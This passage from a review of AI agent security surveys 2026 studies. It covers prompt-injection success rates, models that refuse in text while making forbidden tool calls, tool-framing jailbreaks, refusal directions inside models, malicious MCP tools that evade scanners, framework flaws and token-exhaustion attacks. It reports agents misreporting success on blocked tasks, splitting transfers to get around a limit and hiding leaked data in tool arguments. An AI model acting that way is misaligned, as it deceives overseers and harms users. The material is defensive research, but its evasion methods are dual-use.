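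Even an updated list of attacks becomes outdated quickly. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September card, the rate for the same model is 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. It also began testing with the filters that pass some requests to older models, but it found that these did not weaken the models on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the likelier explanation for the higher rates.

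The two coding tests, which used the same 40 scenarios and differed only in the attacker, show a much larger effect. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The share of attempts that succeeded rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5 and from 0.3% to 19.47% against the smaller Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker but less safe against the stronger one.

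Anthropic calls this test highly permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with each try. These differences are a good reason not to read 91% as the chance of a real break-in. They matter less for widely sold coding agents, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it in private before approaching a victim.

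Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, describes a public challenge in which participants emailed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. The agent had been instructed in its system prompt never to disclose credentials or run commands because of something in an email. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Willison takes the result as a sign that training against injection is working, but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

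However, testing a model on one narrow task can understate its vulnerability elsewhere. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on the same model failed in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

### How a low rate grows over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

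P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, is a good example because it was measured at three points. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its results on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.047, at least one of ten attempts should succeed with probability 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%.

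| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but greatly overstates the risk at 100, probably because 4.7% is an average over scenarios that vary widely in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average would still be 4.7%, but the success rate would be about 31% after ten attempts and could never exceed 50%. Whenever the odds differ between scenarios, the formula overstates the average success rate over repeated attempts.

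The same pattern appears in later tests. Attacks on Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. In the first coding test of Fable 5.1, 9.26% of all attempts succeeded, yet in nine of the 40 scenarios all 200 attempts failed. Developers may find the list of scenarios where attacks succeeded more useful than these percentages, because the weakness is concentrated there.

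Assuming that attempts are independent can also make an estimate based on the first-attempt success rate too low, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has better odds on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Detection limits the number of attempts, k. In the email challenge, the flood of messages led Google to suspend an account.

An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. If each agent had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker could expect one success on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. But a thousand copies of the same model, reading the same text in similar harnesses, will tend to respond alike. The average number of victims per email would still be one, but most emails would succeed against nobody, and an occasional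 one would succeed against hundreds of users.

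## Experiments comparing what models say with what they do

In the attacks described so far, a stranger's text changed what an agent did for an innocent user. An agent can also cause harm because its own user asks it to, and developers train models to refuse such requests. A chatbot that only writes text avoids the harm by refusing, but an agent can write a refusal and still make the harmful tool call. Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant for another traveller's bookings. If the assistant fetches them from the booking server and then replies that it can't share private data, anyone who reads only the reply will conclude that it refused.

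Several experiments in 2026 measured how often a model's reply doesn't match its tool calls. The failure is in the reasoning layer, because the same model writes the reply and chooses the call, while the tools work as specified.

### Scoring the reply and the calls separately

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model acted as an assistant in six regulated fields (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure), with four or five mock tools per field. Seven scenarios in each field contained a request for something forbidden. Most of these requests used a known trick, such as posing as a senior official or inventing an emergency, and one was direct. Two further scenarios contained requests for permitted data, to check that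 the scoring didn't flag ordinary work.

Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced prompt also told it to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool. The tool-encouraging prompt told it to call the relevant tools first and proactively. They also varied whether the request named a tool and whether software monitored or blocked the calls, and they ran each combination three times. After they removed duplicates and errors, 17,420 runs remained, of which 13,533 were attacks.

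They scored each run x in two ways. F(x) is the set of forbidden calls that the model attempted, and fixed rules decide which calls are forbidden. The run is safe at the level of tool calls (TC-safe) if F(x) is empty. It is safe at the level of text (T-safe) if the final reply contains a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers planted in the tools. Software detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The gap measure combines the two scores:

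GAP(x) = T-safe(x) ∧ ¬TC-safe(x)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not", so a run counts towards the gap if the model refused in text and also attempted a forbidden call. A second measure covers runs in which a forbidden call went along with personal data (pii) in the reply:

LEAK(x) = ¬TC-safe(x) ∧ pii(x)

No run can count as both, because a T-safe reply contains no personal data. A model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that a model is safe. Dividing the number of GAP runs by the number of T-safe runs is more informative, because it gives the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call.

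### Refusals that came with forbidden calls

GPT-5.2 produced the starkest result. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, 266 of its replies refused in text, and 211 of those came with a forbidden call:

211 / 266 = 79.3%

A grader who saw only the text would pass all 266 replies, but one who also saw the tool calls would pass 55 of them. The equivalent rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models.

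Under the same prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 84% of attack runs. These refusals accounted for 28% of runs. In another 54%, the reply itself disclosed personal data, which a text-only grader could catch.

The safety-reinforced prompt made such cases rarer, but 219 remained, about 5% of the attack runs under that prompt, and they occurred with every model. In 167 of them, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Nearly half came from the legal scenarios, where words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" seem to prompt a written refusal without stopping the call.

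In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details in its reply with "[REDACTED]" while sending the real values, such as social security numbers, in the arguments of a tool call. In another run, Claude correctly identified a jailbreak in its written reasoning and resolved not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The software blocked these calls, which would otherwise have succeeded. Claude had relied on the tools to make a decision that the experimenters had assigned to the model.

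### How much of the difference is tool use

The table gives the percentage of attack runs without a forbidden call. The last two columns, both for the neutral prompt, show how much of that percentage depends on whether the model used any tools.

| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Safe among runs with a call | Runs with no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 24 | 74 |
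| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 11 | 22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 14 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 14 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 11 | 14 |

Claude's large lead comes mostly from runs in which it called no tools. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models were safe only 11 to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoided tools and did not apply the rules much better than the other models.

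Excluding runs without a tool call seems too harsh, because calling nothing is often the right response to a forbidden request. The share of Claude's runs without a call rose to 93% under the safety-reinforced prompt and fell to 66% under the tool-encouraging one, so the model was at least responding to its instructions. DeepSeek is a clearer case of avoidance. Its safe rate more than doubled under the tool-encouraging prompt because the share of runs without a call rose from 7% to 35%, which nobody has explained. To tell good judgment from reluctance to use tools, a tester would have to check whether the same model completes legitimate tasks with the same tools.

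The mock tools returned all their data to any caller, so the results show what models attempted, not what a hospital's database would have released. The definition of a forbidden call was also broad. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted, and what the model had asked for mattered only in pharmaceuticals and infrastructure. The same rules flagged 3.8% of the legitimate runs, including 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Errors on that scale could noticeably shift DeepSeek's scores, but they are too small to explain the overall result.

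Timing is a more serious complication. The software looked for a refusal in the final reply, which came after all the calls had ended. A model might have opened a file, found private records and then withheld them, roughly as the travel assistant did in the example above. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that some of the 219 cases may be of this kind, but argue that the query is itself the violation. A late refusal can still protect data that the model has only read, but it can't reverse a payment or restore a deleted file.

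### Blocked calls and repeated attempts

In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced leaks in all six models, by 6 (Claude) to 31 (GLM) percentage points. It had no detectable effect on how many runs included an attempted forbidden call. The largest change in any model was 4.5 points, and the experiment could easily have missed effects smaller than 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore describe such controls as a way to catch forbidden calls rather than to change the model's behaviour.

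The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the experiment could hardly have detected a deterrent effect, because a model learned about the controls only when the software denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. A better test would count attempts after the first denial. Cartagena and Teixeira noticed informally that some models stopped after a denial, while others tried different tools or even reported success on a task the software had blocked.

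Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, also counted attempts separately from outcomes. They tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. When asked to move $2,000, a model without tools explained that this would exceed the limit. With tools, it made two transfers of $1,000. When the bank blocked violations, the model attempted to transfer the full $2,000.

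The paper reports that, on tasks requiring some arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. It concludes that blocking can hide persistent bad behaviour. However, the second figure is exactly half of the first, and the sample of 100 appears to combine 50 runs in which the bank blocked violations with 50 in which it didn't. If so, the difference is little evidence about the model. Blocking can still hide bad behaviour, because a log of completed transfers would omit every attempt that the bank had stopped.

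### Results from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all six tested in *Mind the GAP*. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest follow-up, covering 30 models in 194,400 trials. It uses 108 plainly unethical workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process, in five languages. The 21 tools are all ordinary, so any harm comes from how the model uses them. An AI judge read each request with the model's reply and tool calls.

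Of the 16,822 trials with a substantive call, 8.57% combined a harmful call with a refusal or an objection. In one such trial, Qwen3-14B set up a bribe to an environmental inspector and then warned the user that bribery is illegal. When the researchers replayed the stored calls in a simulated company, the calls changed something in 69% of the trials in this group, despite the refusal or objection.

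The 8.57% is the share of calls that came with an objection, while GPT-5.2's 79.3% is the share of refusals that came with a call, so the two are not comparable. Measured in roughly the same way as the 8.57%, GPT-5.2's worst result would be about a third. The 8.57% is also imprecise. One of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with only two thirds of the judge's labels for calls that came with an objection. Allowing for such errors, the estimate is 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%.

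Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no calls in response to harmful requests. Gemini also completed all 110 of its legitimate tasks, so a general reluctance to use tools cannot explain its record. Llama 4 Scout made a substantive call in 272 trials, and in 137 of those it both acted harmfully and objected. Across all models, the rate of harmful action rose from 2.76% to 13.64% when the researchers replaced a system prompt about ethics with a neutral one. The language of the request also affected at least some models. Under the ethical prompt, Llama 3.1 8B acted harmfully on 1.23% of requests in English and 40.22% in Hindi.

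DeepSeek V3.2 had very different results in the two studies. It attempted a forbidden call in 79% of attack runs under the neutral prompt in *Mind the GAP*, but acted harmfully in only 0.28% of its trials in *Lumen-bench*. Even if every harmful trial had used the neutral prompt, the rate under that prompt would be below 0.6%. The gap most likely comes from differences between the tests. *Lumen-bench* states the wrongdoing openly and its judge looks for harm, while *Mind the GAP* disguises many of its requests and usually counts any access to sensitive data as a forbidden call. Neither percentage is a general failure rate for the model.

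The newer results suggest that some developers have largely closed the gap for blatant requests, but they don't show that it has closed for disguised ones. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compares 1,040 pairs of prompts that express the same harmful intent either directly or as a series of tool operations. Framing the request as tool operations lowered refusals from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b. Requests involving fraud and discrimination got through much more often than those involving hate speech, probably because the harm in hate speech lies in the words and does not break down into innocent-looking steps.

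### The same request with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira compared a reply with the calls in the same run. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked a different question: if a model refuses a request in chat, will it also refuse when it has tools? They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions, one for ordinary chat, one with tools, and one with tools and extra pressure on the model. This gave 384 matched sets of harmful requests for each of five open models. Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is:

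Δ = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Because the denominator contains only requests the model refused in chat, a model can't score well or badly just by refusing often. With tools and no extra pressure, Δ ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B, although the two refused similar shares of harmful requests in chat (67% and 75%). Size did not predict Δ either, since Llama 3.1 70B had less than half the rate of the much smaller Qwen. The comparison again depends on how often a model calls tools. Command R called one on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

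The versions with tools also mention the tools by name, so this experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) changed one thing at a time in eight open models. A system prompt that described the model as an agent, without giving it any tools, had little consistent effect. Adding the tool definitions lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the researchers told the models to answer in ordinary prose. An explicit order to act lowered refusals further. The tool definitions alone produced 35 to 88% of the total drop, or 23 to 62% when the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to call tools. The total drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which went from refusing 94% of requests to 10%.

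Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because an AI judge graded the chat replies while software checked for particular tool calls. The drop between the versions with tool definitions and the versions with an order to act doesn't have this problem, because the same software scored both.

### The refusal signal inside the model

Researchers can look for the cause in open models because they can read and alter the numbers that a model computes as it works. At each layer of the network, these numbers form a long vector, x. Gupta and colleagues averaged this vector over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

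r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

The refusal signal for a prompt is the projection x · r, which measures how far the prompt's vector x extends in the direction r. The method follows Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that removing such a direction made chat models stop refusing.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were present. The signal also helped predict whether the model would make an unsafe call. In pairs of prompts where only one led to an unsafe call, that prompt had the weaker signal 76 to 86% of the time. Gupta and colleagues then restored the signal in runs with tools to its level in the matching chat prompt, and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

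| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe calls removed by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

The weaker signal does not seem to be the whole cause, since restoring it did not remove nearly all the unsafe calls. Only Gemma came close, and it had few to begin with. In most of the successful cases, the model made no call at all. When a model still made a call, the call was unsafe 80 to 96% of the time. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model makes a call much more than which call it makes. In Mistral and Llama, turning the signal up further until nearly all unsafe calls disappeared also removed 87 to 90% of the legitimate ones.

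The signal may explain so little because a model spreads refusal over many directions and layers, in which case restoring one number at one layer would repair only part of it. The chosen direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Rodríguez and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about harm remained readable in their models when tools were present. A direction they had derived from chat prompts still distinguished harmful from benign requests, with ranking accuracies between 76% and 91%. But with tools, the harm reading had to be stronger before the models refused. For the third of requests with the weakest harm readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. Tools also moved the internal vector no more along the harm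 direction than along random directions. The weaker signal that Gupta and colleagues measured might therefore partly reflect a general change in the model's state, although the two teams mostly studied different models.

Refusals with tools were also easier to break. Rodríguez and colleagues ran an automated attack that alters a prompt step by step, using requests that the model had refused both in chat and with tools. Within 40 steps, the attack broke 92% of Qwen3-8B's refusals with tools, compared with 25% of those in chat.

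Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that developers train refusals mainly on text, and that a model chooses its tool calls through a partly separate process that this training does not fully reach. Some evidence from inside models is consistent with this. In seven models, Rodríguez and colleagues disabled the neurons that contributed most to the harm reading in one setting. This disturbed the reading in that setting more than disabling the other setting's neurons did. However, their experiments can't show which stage of training produced the difference.

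### Does refusal training carry over to actions?

If separate processes produced a model's text and its tool calls, teaching it to refuse in text would not make its tool calls safer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins* with seven small open models and a tool that fetches a web page. The user supplied an address and asked the model to use the page for one of 296 harmful purposes. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of the resulting tool calls, ranging from none for Mistral 7B to 47% for Mistral Nemo.

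Fetching a page is much less serious than making a payment, and the harm in this study lies in the answer that follows. Nawal and colleagues therefore also graded the runs without a call:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral 7B's results show why the second term matters. The model fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the remaining runs, bringing its overall rate of harm to 67.2%. A grader who looked only at tool calls would have missed most of this harm, just as a grader who looks only at text misses tool calls made alongside a refusal.

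Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers, none of which involved a tool. Afterwards, harmful calls fell by 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and all three still fetched pages for at least 95% of benign requests. Training on text alone can therefore change whether a model calls a tool. Of the other four models, Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer legitimate ones, Granite and Mistral 7B stopped fetching pages even for benign requests, and Qwen2.5 produced garbled, repeated tool calls. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to know how much of this pattern was due to chance.

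Training on examples of refusal during a task may be more dependable than training on text-only refusals. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes training computer-operating agents on records of whole tasks, including 81 in which the agent refuses to continue. Leaving out those 81 records reduced the share of attacks the agent avoided from 66.3% to 13.0%. The experiment did not include an equal number of text-only refusals, so it can't show that refusals have to be taught through actions. Testing this would require training copies of one model on matched sets of each kind and checking that both copies still complete legitimate work.

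## Studies of tool code, permissions and call handling

A tool can cause harm even when the model chooses well. The travel assistant may be right to look up a hotel, but the lookup tool can still copy the user's passwords to a stranger, and better judgment in the model would not prevent this. In the experiments on refusals, by contrast, the tools worked as specified and the model chose badly. Researchers mostly study tool security by reading and running the tools' code, often with no model involved, so their results are usually counts of flaws, which can't be compared with attack success rates.

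### Undisclosed behaviour in tools

A model chooses a tool from its definition and normally never sees the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the example of a weather tool that also stores each city the user asks about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had innocent reasons, but neither the model nor the user knows about these extras. By their definition, a tool is inconsistent if:

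(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ is what the tool does, Ψ is its side effects, ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not contained in". A tool therefore fails if it does a different job from the one described or has any side effect that the description leaves out.

Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers. Because a model's answer can depend on how the question is framed, they asked once whether the two matched and once whether they conflicted, and added a third step when the answers contradicted each other. The model found inconsistencies in 9.93% of the tools. The most common problem was overclaiming, where the code does less than described, so the share of tools with hidden extra behaviour must be smaller.

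Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, studied tools that an attacker makes harmful on purpose. Such an attack has three conditions: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it for a task, and its code does something malicious. Earlier research had concentrated on the first two, for example on poisoned descriptions that make an agent prefer one tool over another. *MalTool* examines the third, using 13 kinds of behaviour:

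| What the tool damages | Behaviours tested |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending its inputs to an attacker; saving them for later theft; sending out local files; searching for credentials; misusing credentials |
| Integrity | Adding false records to the agent's memory or documents; deleting files; deleting records; downloading a hostile program |
| Availability | Tying up the processor; tying up the graphics chip; delaying the response; encrypting files |

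Hu and colleagues had coding models write 100 tools for each of 13 behaviours. They ran every tool in a closed environment with invented files, credentials and services, and accepted it only if the intended effect occurred, such as data reaching a test server. They also rejected tools whose code was too similar to earlier ones. All 1,300 accepted tools worked when retested on fresh cases. Without these checks, the success rate ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the model and the behaviour. Safety training did not prevent the models from writing the tools. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced tools for all 13 behaviours at an average cost of one to three cents per tool.

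The researchers then inserted this code into 5,727 real tools from public directories. They set up and ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all 130 did their advertised jobs while also carrying out the hidden behaviour, so someone who graded only the agent's reply could see a correct answer each time. This is strong evidence that the action layer can do harm by itself once an agent calls an altered tool. But the researchers assumed that the tool had already been installed and selected, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a whole attack would succeed.

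### How well scanners detect malicious tools

Companies that run tool directories could scan each tool before listing it. Hu and colleagues tested six scanners on the malicious tools and on 1,147 unaltered code repositories of real tools. The table averages the results over the 13 behaviours. The last row counts a tool as flagged if any of the six scanners flagged it.

| Scanner | Missed, standalone malicious tools | Missed, malicious code inside real tools | Unaltered repositories flagged |
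|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | over 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, caught almost nothing. This is understandable, because a tool that reads a file and contacts a server looks much like ordinary software, and the agent has permission to run it. The combined scanners seem to do well on malicious code inside real tools, but they also flagged two thirds of the repositories that contained no malicious code. Some of their correct detections were therefore probably triggered by the original tool's code rather than the malicious code added to it.

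The combined scanners had the highest overall accuracy, 81%. However, 7,027 of the 8,174 items used to calculate this were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%. Malicious tools are probably rare in a real directory. If one in a thousand were malicious, the combined scanners would flag roughly 700 to 900 harmless tools for each malicious one they caught. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the flagged real tools by hand and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

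Cisco's scanner is the most useful of the six for a directory that can't review hundreds of false alarms, but it has large gaps. It caught 95% of the standalone tools that sent their inputs to an attacker and none of those that added false records to a database. A scanner that looks for suspicious network traffic would tend to miss tools that add false records, because many legitimate tools also write to databases. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a tool's code with its description, which is roughly what Shi and colleagues' checker does. This comparison could still miss an attack if the attacker describes the harmful step in innocent terms.

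### Accidental flaws in frameworks and servers

Most vulnerable tools come from honest developers who made a mistake. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite an early study, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

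Some frameworks had the model write a short program to answer a question, such as a calculation, and then ran it on the application's server. Anyone who could ask a question could therefore influence what the server ran. Liu and colleagues traced which framework functions led to code execution, then tested them. They found 20 flaws, including one that gave access to files instead of running code. Developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The researchers also attacked 51 applications that looked vulnerable and succeeded against 17.

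The model wrote the hostile program in these attacks, but writing code on request was its intended function. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted source of code and to validate its output before running it. By that standard, the frameworks were at fault because they ran the code unchecked.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities from systems built around language models. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) scanned 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers for tools that pass an argument unchecked into a system command, a network request or a file path. They found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers by publication. For each flaw, they got a model-driven agent to call the tool and produce a visible harmful effect. This is harder than calling the tool from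 a script, because the model often cleaned up a suspicious value before passing it on. A tester who tries an attack only once through the chat window may therefore wrongly conclude that the tool is safe.

Sun and colleagues also compared their scanner with two others on 130 servers with known flaws. Theirs missed 8%, while the others missed 64% and 73%. The comparison favours their scanner, because it had originally found 67 of the 130 flaws. If all ten of its misses were among the 63 flaws that other people had found, it missed 16% of those, which is still far below the other two scanners' overall rates. Cisco's scanner, one of the other two, flagged 25% of the servers without flaws in this comparison but only 1% of the unaltered repositories in *MalTool*. Sun and colleagues ran it with a language model that judged tool descriptions, so a scanner's error rate seems to depend heavily on its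 settings and on what it is used to detect.

The largest count comes from Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*. Their scanner produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 MCP servers, about 2.7 per server. Sun and colleagues found about 0.003 flaws per repository, roughly a thousand times fewer. The two studies can both be right because they counted different things. Sun and colleagues counted only new flaws of three kinds that they had triggered through an agent, and excluded tools designed to perform powerful operations. Zha and colleagues counted unconfirmed reports, including file access that was merely too broad. They tested 150 of their reports in a sandbox and confirmed 124 (83%).

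In these studies, a flaw is confirmed when someone produces the harmful effect on a copy of the code. This shows that the flaw exists, but not how many people run the affected version, whether a stranger could reach it, or how often attackers have exploited it. Evidence about exploitation has to come from logs and reports of real cases. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which assesses servers reachable from the internet, notes that Sun and colleagues tested no deployed servers.

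How a study selects servers can also distort its counts. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, argues that most studies favour working servers because they use popular ones or repair servers until they start. In a random sample of 400 servers, 58.8% of tools lacked the optional safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked collection. Flaws may not follow the same pattern, but the difference is a good reason to be wary of any single percentage for "MCP servers".

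### Excess permissions and borrowed authority

A tool with sound code can still do harm if it runs with more authority than its task needs. An agent usually acts through credentials, such as a password or an access token, and the service that receives them checks only whether they are valid, not who wanted the action.

An agent's authority can leak to a tool, because a tool on the user's machine typically inherits the agent's access to files. According to Hu and colleagues, these files can include the agent's memory, its collection of documents and its stored credentials. Suppose the travel assistant's user installs a currency converter. The converter needs only two currencies and an amount, but it may be able to read the file that holds the email password, even though the model never passed it the password and does not control this access. The converter does not automatically see the user's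 request or the conversation, though, unless the model includes them in the call.

Authority can also pass to the person who makes the request, as in the earlier booking example of the confused deputy problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar case in document retrieval. If a company's search tool does not check access rights, an employee can ask an ordinary question and receive passages from files they are not allowed to open. Nobody has to trick the model, because it is summarising what the tool returned. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that overly broad tokens for cloud services let an attacker move from one service to others or run up charges.

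*Exposed by Design* notes that researchers had already documented confused deputies and broken authorization in agents before MCP existed. MCP has not removed these problems. Zha and colleagues point out that its authorization scheme is optional and that, by public accounts, developers have adopted it unevenly.

The evidence on excess access is weaker than the evidence on flaws in code. The mechanism is clear, but none of these studies measured how many deployed agents have more access than they need. Measuring this would be difficult. The code shows what a tool can do with a credential, but the customer's administrator usually sets the credential's scope elsewhere, so a scan of public repositories would miss most excess access. The usual remedy, giving each tool only the access its task requires, would also limit the damage from malicious and flawed tools.

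### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Chu used the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a harmful sequence of authorised calls and gave reasoned examples. Zha and colleagues looked for such sequences in real code. In their leading example, one tool on a server runs commands but rejects any on a list of dangerous ones, and another tool writes files. The first tool checks the command but not the contents of the files it uses, so the two tools together can do what the list is meant to prevent. The tools are connected only when a model or a user calls them in a certain order. A conventional scanner would miss this connection because it follows calls within the code, and neither tool's code refers to the other.

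Their scanner first works out what each tool reads, writes and changes. It then builds a graph that links two tools if one could supply data to the other or create the conditions it needs. A path that ends in a dangerous operation is a candidate. The number of possible links grows quickly, since *n* tools have *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. A server with nine tools, about the average in this study, has 72. The scanner therefore discards links that don't fit the tools' structure and data types before it writes a report.

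Of the scanner's 27,123 reports, 8,422 (31%) involved more than one tool. Zha and colleagues tested 20 of these and confirmed 19. When they repeated only the last call of each confirmed sequence, the harmful effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the combination of calls caused the harm. Because the sample was small, the true share of correct reports among the 8,422 could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. The 31% is a share of the scanner's reports, so it doesn't measure how common such sequences are.

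The scanner also considers only tools on the same server. If the travel assistant's email tool and web tool came from different companies, the graph would not show the leak of a private detail through a web request. The study therefore probably undercounts this important kind of sequence.

Where the fault lies depends on what the server was supposed to prevent. If its developer meant to prevent deletion and another tool offers a way around the block, the action layer has failed, even if the model had a legitimate reason for each call. If no rule covered the combination of calls, the fault is in the design. In the simulated bank described earlier, the reasoning failed as well, because the model split a transfer after being told not to.

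*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that security checks have to cover the full record of calls, results and intermediate states. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) reports another weakness of checking single calls. The call that is checked can differ from the call that runs, even when each component follows its documentation.

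### Correct answers at hundreds of times the cost

An attacker can also do harm without stealing or changing anything. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious tool server that withholds the correct result while its messages lead the agent through a series of long, unnecessary calls. The server then returns the result, and the agent finishes the task.

They tried this with six models on two sets of tool-use tasks. Cost here means the number of tokens the model writes, which largely determines the bill. The worst case was Mistral Large, whose average rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255:

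57,255 / 87 ≈ 658

Even the smallest increase was about 66-fold. Depending on the model and task set, 76% to 96% of queries showed the increase and still ended with a correct answer. The models' normal success rates were 84% to 100%, so the attack spoiled some tasks, but most users would have noticed nothing wrong with the answer. Energy use rose 100- to 560-fold. Other work on the same machines slowed to about half its normal speed, so the attack could also affect customers who never used the malicious tool.

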